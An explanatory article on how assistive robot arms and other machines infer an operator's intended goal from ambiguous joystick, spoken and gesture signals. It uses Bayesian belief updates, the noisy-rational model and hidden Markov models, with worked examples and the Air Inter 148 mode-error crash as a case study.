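# How robots and autonomous vehicles interpret ambiguous human signals

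## What is an ambiguous signal, and what does it mean to resolve one?

People direct robots and automated vehicles with joysticks, spoken instructions and gestures, and sometimes with the electrical activity of their muscles or brain. These signals rarely specify everything the person wants, so the machine has to estimate the rest. Engineers mostly treat this as a probability problem. The machine has a list of things the person might want, computes how well each one fits the signal, and acts on the result.

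A woman is using a joystick to steer a robot arm toward one of two cups on a table. One cup is on the left and the other is on the right, and the robot's hand starts some way back, midway between them. She pushes the stick straight ahead, which brings the hand closer to both cups, so nobody could tell from the push alone which one she wants.

The push is the signal, which is anything a person does to direct a machine. She is the operator, whose intention the machine is meant to serve. Her intention is what she wants the machine to do, and it is also called a goal because it concerns a particular object. The two cups form the candidate set, the list of intentions the machine treats as possible. The machine gives each candidate a probability, and these probabilities, which sum to 1, are its belief. "Belief" is a technical term for these numbers and doesn't imply that the machine has a mind.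 Resolving the signal means choosing one candidate and acting on it. That candidate is the resolved intention, whether or not it matches the operator's own.

Very similar set-ups are common in the research. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) use an assistive arm that must reach for one of several objects, and define the belief as a probability for each object. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) uses bottles on a table instead of cups. When the operator moves the joystick left, the probability of the left bottle goes up.

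Both are examples of shared autonomy, in which the operator's commands and the robot's own control together determine the motion. It lies between teleoperation, where the person controls every movement, and full autonomy. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the early 1970s and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers designed systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable control actions. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical system into three components: one infers the goal, one generates a helpful command, and one blends that command with the operator's. The blending rule is called arbitration. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues classified, 54 used joysticks, keyboards or similar direct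 controls, the most common type of input, and only four used language.

### Ambiguity, noise and vagueness

A signal is ambiguous when two or more candidate intentions explain it about equally well. An intention explains a signal well if a person who has it would be likely to produce that signal. The probability that she would is called the likelihood. For example, a person may well begin by pushing straight ahead whether she wants the left cup or the right cup. The push is ambiguous because its likelihoods under the two intentions are close.

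Ambiguity therefore depends on the scene as well as the signal. Without the right-hand cup, the same push would have only one reading. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguity in language the same way, as a joint property of the instruction and the scene. The phrase "the cup", for example, is clear in a room with one cup but becomes ambiguous when there is a second.

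Noise is a different problem, in which something corrupts the signal between the person's intention and the machine. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, model each joystick input as the sum of a vector pointing from the robot's hand to the goal and a random error. The error can be large. Some people with severe motor impairments steer by sipping and puffing on a straw, and *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) lists several sources of error: breath is hard to regulate, saliva gathers in the straw, and the operator gets tired or tense. If an operator means to give a soft puff but gives a hard one, the robot receives an unambiguous command that she did not intend.

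The two problems interact. If operators always pointed exactly at their goal, even a slight lean of the stick would show which cup they wanted. But people's hands are imprecise, so a slight lean to the left may come from someone who wants the cup on the right. The more error the machine has to allow for, the less it can conclude from the lean. Even a push with no error can be ambiguous, because an operator who plans to go forward first and turn later gives a signal that fits both cups.

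An intention is vague when the person has not decided exactly what she wants. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) connects vagueness with concepts that have no sharp boundary. Its example is an instruction to clean a table thoroughly, which doesn't specify how clean the table must be. An instruction to pick up "the apple", by contrast, is ambiguous when several apples lie on the table. "Move closer to the table", in a room with several tables, is both ambiguous and vague, because it doesn't specify which table or how close. The joystick operator's intention is vague if she is thirsty and has started forward but has not yet picked a cup. Analyzing her push cannot reveal a choice she has not made, so the machine can only wait or prompt her to choose.

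Researchers do not use the terms "ambiguity", "uncertainty" and "noise" consistently. Sun and colleagues criticize this inconsistency, quoting one author for whom uncertainty is "also known as ambiguity". They reserve "uncertainty" for incomplete knowledge, such as whether a toy car that the robot cannot see is really under the table. But they classify a speech recognition failure caused by passing background noise as a kind of ambiguity. It is more practical to classify that failure as noise, because the two problems have different remedies. Repeating the sentence in a quieter moment fixes a bad recording, but "the apple" still fits every apple on the table even when the microphone picks it up clearly.

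### Bayes's rule on the two cups

Bayes's rule is the theorem of probability that turns an old belief and a new signal into a new belief. Multiply the old probability of each candidate by the likelihood of the signal under that candidate, then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. For a candidate *g* and a signal *u*:

new b(g) = P(u | g) × b(g) ÷ Σ [ P(u | g′) × b(g′) ]

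Here b(g) is the belief in *g* before the signal, P(u | g) is the likelihood, and the sum runs over every candidate *g′* in the set. The belief before the first signal is the prior. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), all goals start with the same probability, the natural choice when nothing favours any one goal.

Suppose the operator's push leans very slightly to the left. The machine's model of human behaviour gives this push a likelihood of 0.6 if she wants the left cup and 0.4 if she wants the right one. Such figures usually come from the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people mostly, but not always, choose the action that best serves their goal. The prior is 0.5 for each cup. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the left cup and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the right. Dividing 0.30 by the sum of the two products, 0.50, gives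 a belief of 0.6 in the left cup.

The likelihoods in this example add up to 1 only by coincidence. One is the probability of the signal if the person wants the left cup, and the other is its probability if the person wants the right cup. Only their ratio affects the resulting belief, so likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.04 would lead to the same one.

For a second push of the same kind, 0.6 becomes the prior, and the belief rises to 0.69. A third push raises it to 0.77. The last column of the table gives the entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

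| Pushes so far | Belief in left cup | Belief in right cup | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Weak evidence thus adds up, but a push that is exactly as likely whichever cup the operator wants leaves the belief unchanged, however often she repeats it. If the prior was 0.7 for the left cup because she usually drinks from that one, the belief stays at 0.7, and a machine that then goes for the left cup is relying only on her usual habit.

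The figures in the table also assume that the pushes are independent once the goal is fixed, meaning that among people who want the same cup, the lean of one push carries no information about the lean of the next. Real signals often violate this assumption. A controller that reads the stick 20 times a second collects six readings in 0.3 seconds. If the operator's hand is just resting a little to the left of centre, those six readings repeat the same piece of evidence, but the belief still climbs to 0.92.

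A related kind of double counting can arise once the robot starts to help, because the robot then causes part of the hand's motion. If it treated that motion as evidence of what the operator wants, its belief in whatever it already favoured would grow stronger. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this by computing the likelihoods from the operator's inputs only.

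### How much uncertainty remains

Entropy summarizes the whole belief in one number. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. Two equally probable cups give 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four cups give 2 bits and eight give 3, while a probability of 1 for a single candidate gives 0. The first push in the table reduces entropy by only 0.03 bits, so it provides very little information.

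In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) use entropy to reason about how much a robot should help. Under assumptions about how the benefit of help varies, they prove that the best level of assistance falls as entropy rises.

Other measures of uncertainty can disagree with entropy. Those used by Gopinath and Argall include the highest probability in the belief and the gap between the two highest. With eight cups, for example, two might have a probability of 0.5 each and the rest none. In a second situation, one cup has 0.5 and the other seven share the remainder equally. The highest probability is the same in both. Entropy is 1 bit in the first and 2.4 bits in the second, so by that measure the second is much more uncertain. But the gap between the top two is zero in the first and 0.43 in the second, which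 has a clear favourite. Which measure a designer should use depends on what the machine can do next. A single question settles the first situation, while in the second a tentative move towards the favourite may be better.

### From signal to action

Systems for interpreting signals use different sensors and mathematics but follow the same stages. The machine lists the possible meanings, uses each signal to update its estimate of which is correct, and then acts, asks for clarification or waits.

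*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows all of this in one robot arm. A large language model receives a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven. The robot sets each goal's prior by how often the model proposes it. It then uses the operator's joystick inputs to update its belief by Bayes's rule, with a higher likelihood for goals whose motion points the same way as hers. While no goal has a belief above 0.8, the robot waits for more evidence and the operator has full control. Above 0.8, the robot adds its own motion at a weight of one tenth, low enough for her to override it. The robot adds new goals to the list as the scene changes.

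The threshold is a design choice. Tung and colleagues let their simulated robot commit to a goal at 0.9. With pushes like those in the table, the operator would pass Fu and colleagues' threshold on the fourth push and Tung and colleagues' on the sixth. Javdani and colleagues use no threshold. Their robot chooses the motion with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each goal. When the hand is far enough back, moving forward helps with both cups, so the robot can do that even if each cup is equally likely to be the goal. Once the hand is directly between the cups, no motion helps with both.

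The remaining option is to ask the operator. This takes their time and attention, but one answer can resolve the ambiguity faster than many small pushes.

The resolved intention is a guess, whichever method the machine uses. Even when nothing malfunctions and the underlying model is accurate, a belief of 0.77 will be wrong about 23% of the time. Tung and colleagues tested a robot with simulated operators who always headed for their true goal, apart from random error. With objects placed at random, the robot's final guess was right in 92% of trials with two objects and 25% of trials with eight, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight. The robot was not confident in all of its wrong guesses, because a trial could also end when the hand reached a destination or after 30 seconds.

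A high belief can be misleading if the model is inaccurate, because it covers only the candidates on the list. An operator might want a bowl that stands behind the two cups but is not in the candidate set. Her pushes straight ahead still change the probabilities of the two cups, which still sum to 1, and a slight lean can raise one of them above 0.9. Fu and colleagues include a safeguard for missing goals, in which the robot selects no candidate when the operator's input points away from the motion for every candidate. The safeguard would not help here, because the bowl is initially in the same direction as the cups.

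Entropy cannot reveal this kind of error either. If the camera misses the right-hand cup, the machine has one candidate, a belief of 1 and an entropy of zero, but the push is as ambiguous as before. Ding and colleagues object to systems that ask for clarification only when their own confidence is low, because a model can be highly confident about an objectively ambiguous instruction. In their example, a surgeon tells a robot to pass "the vial" from a tray that holds a harmless herbal extract and a lethal dose of anaesthetic.

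## Why do people's signals to robots so often have several readings?

An assistive robot arm can move in more ways than a joystick can control at once. Specifying the position of the arm's gripper takes three numbers, its orientation takes three more, and how far it is open takes a seventh. A basic joystick provides only two, one for tilting forward and back and one for tilting side to side. Designers therefore divide the arm's movements into groups, called control modes, and the operator switches modes to change which group the joystick controls.

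The same push on a robot arm's joystick can have several meanings, depending on the mode. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LAMS*, describe an arm on which pushing the stick up moves the hand forward, raises it, tilts it upward or opens the gripper. Pushing the stick left moves the hand left or rotates it in one of two ways.

The robot's software tracks the mode, so it can identify which movement the operator has commanded, but that command leaves out most of what she intends. Suppose she wants a mug whose handle faces away from the robot, so the hand has to turn as well as move forward. While the stick controls forward motion, she cannot command the turn, and the robot receives a zero for rotation whether or not she wants the hand to turn. If the robot's model treated that zero as her choice, it would wrongly lower the probability of every goal that requires a turn.

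Some modes reveal more about the operator's goal than others. With two cups side by side at the same height, a sideways movement helps show which one the operator wants, but raising the hand does not. Gopinath and Argall built an algorithm that uses this difference. It simulates a short movement along each of the robot's dimensions, calculates how the belief would change, and puts the operator in the mode whose movements would best separate the goals. In a pilot study with eight people, this help significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it was more useful with more limited interfaces.

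Switching modes takes time and affects the route people choose. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa had six able-bodied people use a robot arm to dial a phone number, pour water and unscrew a jar. The joystick twisted to provide a third axis, but the arm still needed three modes. Participants spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, and they got no faster at it over about half an hour and more than 100 switches.

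In a second experiment, people steered a simulated robot that moved vertically in one mode and horizontally in the other. When each mode switch took an extra second, some people stopped using a short tunnel to the goal and went around the obstacles instead, because the longer route needed fewer switches. A robot that expected people to take the shortest path could wrongly infer from the detour that they had a different goal.

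### Mode errors and the crash of Air Inter 148

An operator makes a mode error when she acts as though the machine were in another mode. Herlant and colleagues interviewed three people who used a Kinova robot arm at home every day, and they found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in. Only a pattern of four small lights showed the mode. The joystick in the experiments also made it easy to enter the wrong mode by accident. To control the gripper, the operator had to press two buttons at once, and releasing them unevenly could switch the arm to moving its hand or turning its wrist. Her next push, meant for the gripper, then moves the whole hand. The robot receives an ordinary command, although some inference models allow for slips by treating the intended command as a hidden variable that may differ from the observed one.

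A mode error may also have caused the crash of Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg that hit a mountain during its approach on the night of 20 January 1992. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and crashed about a minute later.

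The pilot could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), one click of the knob changed the setting by 0.1 degrees in one mode and by 100 feet per minute in the other. Starting from zero, 33 clicks gave either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. The window showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Airbus A320-111*. Letters beneath the number indicated the mode, but the digits were three times as large.

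One button changed the horizontal and vertical modes together. One setting paired steering by compass heading with vertical speed, and the other paired steering by track over the ground with flight path angle. The captain had been following headings from the air traffic controller, so he needed to press the button before he entered an angle.

Investigators could not establish that he forgot to do so. The flight recorders did not store the active mode, and the pilots' recorded conversation did not reveal it. The Commission of Investigation therefore simulated the descent in both modes. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. Vertical speed mode fitted the recorded data better, and the investigators concluded it was almost certainly active.

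Investigators could not be certain why the autopilot had a target of 3,300 feet a minute. The crew may have made a mode error, believing that angle mode was on because they had forgotten to change modes or had pressed an identical button nearby. Or the captain may have known that he was in vertical speed mode but, while concentrating on lining up with the runway, dialled the "33" he remembered from his briefing. The Commission of Investigation rated both explanations "quite probable". The FAA summary slightly overstates this finding when it reports that the investigation considered the mode error "highly probable".

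The investigators also considered an equipment fault, which they could not rule out but thought unlikely. Reported incidents suggested that about once every 100,000 flying hours, pilots made a mode error and did not notice it for some time. At that rate, the 1.4 million hours A320s had flown by the end of 1992 would have included about 14 such errors. Over the same period, the Commission of Investigation knew of only one control unit that had passed a wrong value to the autopilot.

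A pilot who wanted to descend at 3,300 feet a minute would have turned the knob in the same way, so the entry alone did not show that it was a mistake. But the situation made that intention very unlikely or, in the terms of Bayes's rule, gave it a very low prior. The investigators noted that the rate was almost three times what pilots customarily used even when they deliberately descended quickly to their minimum height. The autopilot interpreted "33" from its mode alone, without estimating what the pilot wanted.

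The crash also happened because neither pilot noticed the steep descent. The investigators could not show that the layout of the controls had caused the error, but they concluded that the design encouraged such mix-ups. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for a "non-ambiguous expression" of the target value. The display later showed "-3300" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, so a pilot who expected "-3.3" was more likely to notice the difference.

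A joystick push has no units for a display to show. One alternative is for the robot to change modes itself. In Tao and colleagues' system, a large language model receives a description of the scene and predicts which movement the operator wants each stick direction to produce. A screen shows the current assignments, and the system learns from the operator's corrections. In a study, ten participants switched modes manually less often with this system and preferred it to the alternatives.

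Automatic mode switching makes an operator's pauses ambiguous. Once the task has started, the system changes modes when the operator pauses for 1.5 seconds, but people also pause to think or to look at the scene. If the operator doesn't check the screen after such a pause, her next push may not do what she expects.

### Goals in the same direction

Even when the operator and the robot agree on the mode, her movement may fit several goals. Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart and the robot's hand is 60 centimetres back, midway between them. The directions to the two cups differ by less than 10 degrees. If her pushes are often off by 5 degrees, a push meant for one cup can easily point closer to the other. When the hand is 20 centimetres away, the directions differ by 28 degrees, and the same error matters much less.

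Early movements are therefore usually the least informative, although early help would save the operator the most work. In the pilot study by Gopinath and Argall, participants could ask the system to choose a more informative mode, and they made most of these requests early in the task. This is consistent with early movements being less informative, although people might also ask early because help saves more work then. In shared-autonomy systems, the robot tends to take more control as its confidence grows. Bowman, Zhang and Zhang (2020) point out in *An Intent-based Task-aware Shared Control Framework for Intuitive Hands Free Telemanipulation* that this usually happens towards the end of the movement, when the hand is already near the goal.

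Moving closer does not always resolve the ambiguity. If one cup stands directly behind the other, the hand moves in the same direction for either cup until it has to go over or around the nearer one. Two intentions can also involve the same object. Bowman and colleagues give the example of an operator who picks up a cup either to drink from it or to pass it to someone else. A single grasp may suit several tasks, so the operator's hand can follow the same path and close in the same way whichever she intends.

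The distinction matters because the robot might choose a different grasp for each task. If it is going to pass the cup to someone, it may be better to leave the handle free. But the robot has already grasped the cup by the time the operator starts to move it towards her mouth or another person. Many systems for reaching choose the most probable goal and discard the rest. Bowman and colleagues argue that this is less suitable for grasping, where one grasp may serve several of the goals that are still possible.

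### Words with more than one reading

Words can specify things that a joystick cannot, such as what the operator wants to do with an object, but they can also be ambiguous. Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, imagine a man, Bob, and a robot, Cindy, working together after a disaster. They have just left a kitchen that contains two medical kits, one on a table and one on a counter. Bob asks, "Can you go back to the kitchen and grab the medical kit?", which could mean either kit.

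Bob's question is ambiguous in two ways. It is referentially ambiguous because "the medical kit" could refer to either kit. It is also pragmatically ambiguous, meaning that his purpose in saying it is unclear. Literally, he is asking whether Cindy is able to fetch the kit, but people often use "Can you...?" to make a request.

The situation often shows whether the speaker is making a request or asking a question. During a rescue, Bob almost certainly wants the kit. An engineer who asks a new robot "Can you lift this box?" may only want to know whether it is strong enough. A robot that mistakes a request for a question answers "yes" and stays where it is, while one that mistakes a question for a request starts moving when nobody wanted it to.

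The answer to the pragmatic question also determines whether the referential one matters. If Bob only wants to know what Cindy can do, and she can carry either kit, her answer is the same for both kits. If he wants her to fetch one, she has to choose between them.

Referential ambiguity is a particular problem for robots because most objects around them have no names of their own. A phone assistant mostly deals with people, songs and businesses, whose names usually identify them. Medical kits rarely have names, as Williams and colleagues note, so people have to distinguish them by their properties or positions. If there are two kits, a robot can tell which one "the kit on the counter" refers to only if it has correctly recognised the counter and located both kits.

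They also separate ambiguity from ignorance. If Cindy knows of two medical kits, Bob's phrase is ambiguous, and he can choose between them. If she knows of none, or is unsure whether the bag she has seen counts as one, she lacks knowledge about the world. Her candidate set may then be empty, and Bob has to explain what a medical kit looks like or where to find one.

Trained professionals also give ambiguous instructions. About 25 minutes before the Air Inter crash, a controller told the crew to "proceed via Luxeuil for a standard arrival Strasbourg". The Commission of Investigation found that two arrival routes fitted this instruction. The co-pilot read it back, a standard check in aviation that the crew has heard correctly. But a word-for-word readback does not show which route the crew has in mind. Similarly, a robot that confirms an order by repeating "the medical kit" does not show which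 kit it has identified.

### What speakers leave out

People also leave out information they expect the listener to already have. Bob doesn't tell Cindy to open the kitchen door before driving through it or to keep the kit closed on the way back. If he had to specify everything, giving the instruction might take longer than fetching the kit himself.

This works as long as both sides share background knowledge, which robots often lack. Williams and colleagues point out that a robot caring for an elderly person is unlikely to know every object in the home or every person its user might mention. If a user asks it to take her tablets to Anna, she may not think to explain who Anna is or which tablets she means, because any member of her family would know.

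Omissions also contributed to the Air Inter crash. The crew intended to use the instrument landing system for runway 23 and then circle round to land on runway 05. The controller at Strasbourg directed them to a reporting point called ANDLO, but he did not specify the runway, the approach procedure or what they should do after ANDLO, and they did not ask. ANDLO was on the approach to runway 05 and was not part of their planned arrival, which was a clue that he expected a different approach. The crew apparently saw no conflict with their plan.

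After the crew had passed ANDLO, the controller cleared them for a direct approach to runway 05, but by then they were too high and too fast to fly it. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) concluded that ambiguities in communication had made the crew late in changing their plan. They then had to line up the aircraft, prepare it for landing and begin the descent in quick succession. That workload made it easier to forget the mode button, if that is what happened.

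### Gestures that could be for anyone

A wave or a raised palm is visible to everyone nearby and often doesn't indicate who should respond, whereas a joystick controls a particular machine and a spoken instruction can start with a name. If two delivery robots approach a warehouse worker and she beckons, each robot has to estimate whether she is signaling to it as well as what she wants. If both assume that she is, they may block each other's way, and if neither does, both stay where they are. Driverless cars have the same problem when a police officer directs several lanes of traffic.

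Air traffic controllers avoid much of this difficulty by using call signs, such as ITF 148 DA for the Air Inter flight, to show which of the many crews on a radio frequency they are addressing. Gestures have no equally precise equivalent, although people can look or point at the person they are addressing.

When a camera tracks the operator's hand, the robot also has to distinguish signals from other movements. An operator can let go of a joystick when she doesn't want the robot to move, but her hand is still in front of the camera when she scratches her nose or reaches for her own drink.

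### What better sensors can and cannot resolve

Better sensors help when a person's behaviour contains useful information that the robot does not yet measure. A camera can capture the position and orientation of an operator's hand at the same time, which a two-axis joystick cannot, so the operator has less need to switch modes. An eye tracker may show which of two cups in the same direction a person wants, because people often look at an object before they reach for it. The direction of a signaller's head and eyes can also help show whom a gesture is for.

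Gopinath and Argall accept that high-quality sensors could improve a robot's estimates, but they avoid such sensors in assistive devices because the sensors are expensive and may make people less willing to use the equipment. Even with hand tracking, the human's movement must still be translated into a robot movement. A robot with two fingers cannot copy a five-fingered grasp, and Bowman and colleagues note that there is no standard way to match human hands to robot hands.

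More precise measurement does not help when the signal never contained the missing information. A better sensor for counting the knob's clicks would not have helped the A320's autopilot, and neither would a better radio have helped the Strasbourg crew, because the instruction they heard left out the runway. A perfect recording of someone grasping a cup may still fit both drinking from it and passing it on. No measurement of an operator's current movement can show whether she will later change her mind. The robot has to get the missing information from elsewhere, such as her habits, the situation or her answer to a question.

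## How does a robot work out a goal from the operator's control movements?

A robot that updates its belief by Bayes's rule needs a likelihood for every goal. Many systems calculate these likelihoods with the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the worse an action is for a person's goal, the less often she picks it. For an action *a* and a goal *g*:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) ÷ Σ [ exp(β × Q(a′, g)) ]

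Q(a, g) scores how well action *a* serves goal *g*. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all available actions *a′* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably people choose well. If β is 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so her signals carry no information. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action.

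Designers often define Q as a cost with a minus sign in front. One natural cost is the extra distance an action adds: the length of the best route that begins with this action, minus the length of the best route overall. In the two-cup example, suppose the operator can push left, forward or right. If she wants the left cup, a push to the left adds nothing, a push forward adds 0.3 and a push to the right adds 1. For the right cup the costs are mirrored. The formula then gives these likelihoods:

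| Push | Left cup, β = 1 | Right cup, β = 1 | Left cup, β = 5 | Right cup, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.474 | 0.174 | 0.813 | 0.005 |
| Forward | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Right | 0.174 | 0.474 | 0.005 | 0.813 |

A forward push is equally likely whichever cup the operator wants, so it leaves the robot's belief at 0.5 for any value of β. A push to the left raises the robot's belief that she wants the left cup from 0.5 to 0.73 if β is 1, and to 0.993 if β is 5. The results differ only because the robot assumes a more careful operator when β is higher.

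### From one push to the next

The update is recursive, so the latest belief already contains everything the model has taken from earlier pushes, and the robot doesn't need to store them.

With the mirrored costs above, a push to the left and a push to the right cancel exactly. If the operator has made *n* more pushes to the left than to the right, the belief in the left cup is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βn)), whatever the total number of pushes. At β = 1, the belief is 0.88 when *n* = 2 and 0.95 when *n* = 3.

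Now suppose she wants the left cup but her hand slips and her first push is to the right. The robot's belief in the left cup drops to 0.27 at β = 1 and to 0.007 at β = 5. One push to the left brings it back to 0.5 in either case, so a high β does not make the slip harder to undo, but the robot may act before she corrects it. If the robot starts to help once its belief in a goal passes 0.8, as Fu and colleagues' arm does, then at β = 5 it moves towards the wrong cup after a single slip. At β = 1 it waits until pushes to one side outnumber pushes to the other by two, so it is also slower to help an operator who never slips.

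Setting β to 5 assumes that someone who wants the left cup will push right about once in 180 pushes. Setting it to 1 assumes about one push in six. The lower value may well be more accurate for an operator with a tremor.

The value of β depends on the units of Q. If a designer measures the extra distance in centimetres instead of metres, β must be a hundred times smaller to give the same likelihoods. Values of β from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers define Q in the same way.

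### When the operator changes her mind

The calculation so far assumes that the operator's goal never changes. Suppose she pushes left five times, which at β = 1 raises the robot's belief in the left cup to 0.993, and then notices that the cup is empty. She needs five pushes to the right to bring that belief back to 0.5, and a sixth to make the right cup the more likely goal.

A hidden Markov model removes this assumption. It describes something that the robot cannot observe, here the goal, which may change from one moment to the next, and a series of observations that depend on it. The goal at the next moment depends only on the current goal, and each signal depends only on the goal at the time. The designer chooses a probability Δ that the goal changes between two updates. Before the robot looks at the next signal, it adjusts its belief to allow for a change:

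adjusted b(g) = (1 − Δ) × b(g) + Δ × (1 − b(g)) ÷ (N − 1)

Here N is the number of candidates. The first term covers the case where the operator already wanted *g* and still does. The second covers the case where she wanted something else and has switched to *g*, assuming she is equally likely to switch to any other candidate. The robot then multiplies the adjusted belief by the likelihoods as before.

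With Δ = 0.1, five pushes to the left raise the robot's belief that the operator wants the left cup to only 0.94. When she changes her mind, the right cup becomes the most likely goal on her second push to the right, with a belief of 0.61.

The drawback is that the robot's belief in a goal gradually weakens without new evidence. If the operator follows her five pushes to the left with two pushes forward, which don't favor either cup, the belief in the left cup falls from 0.94 to 0.85 and then to 0.78. The same can happen when she lets go of the stick. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, compared several inference methods during periods when the operator gave no command. The recursive method's belief drifted back to the proportions implied by its switching probabilities, while the belief of a method based only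 on distance hardly changed. Some drift is reasonable because a long pause might mean that the operator is reconsidering, but she might also have stopped to rest her hand.

How fast the robot forgets depends on both Δ and how often it updates. With Δ = 0.1, a robot that updates once a second assumes that the operator changes her goal every ten seconds on average, while one that updates ten times a second assumes an average of one second between changes.

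### Jain and Argall's experiments

Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, tested a model of this kind on the Kinova MICO, an assistive arm with a two-fingered gripper. Twelve able-bodied people aged 19 to 35, none of whom had used a robot arm before, operated it with a three-axis joystick. Jain and Argall compared four ways of inferring the goal:

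| Method | Evidence it uses | Treatment of earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic | Current distance to each goal | Ignores it |
| Memory-based | How far the hand's route so far departs from the best route to each goal | Keeps all of it, with no allowance for a change of goal |
| Recursive, distance only | Distance to each goal at every update | Keeps it, but allows for a change of goal (Δ = 0.1) |
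| Recursive, distance and commands | The same distances, plus the operator's commands under the noisy-rational model | Keeps it, but allows for a change of goal (Δ = 0.1) |

Computing Q exactly for every possible joystick command on a real arm would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. The robot's own controller can generate a command towards any goal. The closer the operator's command is in direction to the controller's command for a goal, the better it fits that goal. The researchers smoothed the evidence over two seconds so that brief corrections would not sharply change the robot's belief about the goal, and they used data from a pilot experiment to fit a single β of 0.045 for all operators.

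Q is an angle here, so this figure can't be compared directly with the much larger 1 and 5 in the cup example. The paper doesn't state the angle's unit. If the unit is degrees, a command that points 30 degrees closer to one goal than to another favours the closer goal by almost four to one. If it is radians, the same command favours that goal by only about 2%, so degrees seem more likely.

In one experiment, participants watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had made with the joystick, in eight scenes with two to four possible goals. They named the object they thought the arm was heading for or said "not sure". In eight of the recordings, the expert switched goals on the way. The participants found the task hard and spent much of the time unsure, though they were right more often than wrong. The recursive method with commands was right for a larger share of the time, but it had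 the advantage of using the joystick commands as well as the arm's movement. Jain and Argall suggest that people also preferred admitting doubt to making a mistake.

In the other experiment, the participants drove the arm themselves through three object-fetching tasks and one pouring and placing task. They went to every goal in each task, and on one extra trial per task they changed goals midway and pressed a button to mark the moment. All four methods ran in the background without helping. The amnesic method was clearly the worst, because it usually identified the right goal only at the end of the movement. The memory-based method was right for more of the time than the full recursive method when the goal stayed the same, and for less of the time when it changed, but neither difference was statistically significant.

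The methods differed more clearly in log-loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a method gives to the true goal. A probability of 0.9 for the true goal contributes 0.1, a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. On trials with a change of goal, the recursive method with commands had a significantly lower log-loss than the memory-based one. The memory-based method often kept giving a high probability to the goal that the operator had just abandoned, much like the model that needed six pushes to change which cup it rated most likely.

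Finally, the participants repeated the tasks with the robot's help. They finished significantly faster, and with fewer mode switches, with either recursive method than without help. They were also faster with the method that used commands than with the one that used distance alone. But everyone appears to have worked in the same order, first without help, then with the distance-only method, then with the method that used commands. The participants were new to robot arms, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

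Using distance as evidence also brings back the double counting that Javdani and colleagues avoid, because the robot's own help shortens the distance to the goal it favours. Jain and Argall's method allows for a change of goal, which limits how confident the robot can become in that goal but does not remove the problem.

### A β for each person

Using one β for twelve able-bodied people with the same joystick is a reasonable simplification, but people who need assistive arms differ far more from one another. In *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) extended the work to people with motor impairments and to a second interface, the sip-and-puff straw. The straw controls one dimension at a time, so operating the arm takes at least six modes, compared with three for the joystick.

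Jain fitted β to each user. The user first drove the robot to several known goals. A program then tried different values of β on the recordings and kept the one with the lowest log-loss, which is the value that made the true goals most probable on average. Jain compared these personal values with values fitted to other users and reported that the personal ones worked better.

The fitted β reflects every reason why commands fail to point at the goal, so it is not a measure of how rational the person is. Jain lists obstacles, distractions and the limits of the interface among these reasons. Suppose the goal lies diagonally ahead and the straw can move the hand either forward or sideways. The best available command is then 45 degrees off the direct line. If Q measures that angle, the fitting procedure will tend to give a lower β even to an operator who always chooses the best command.

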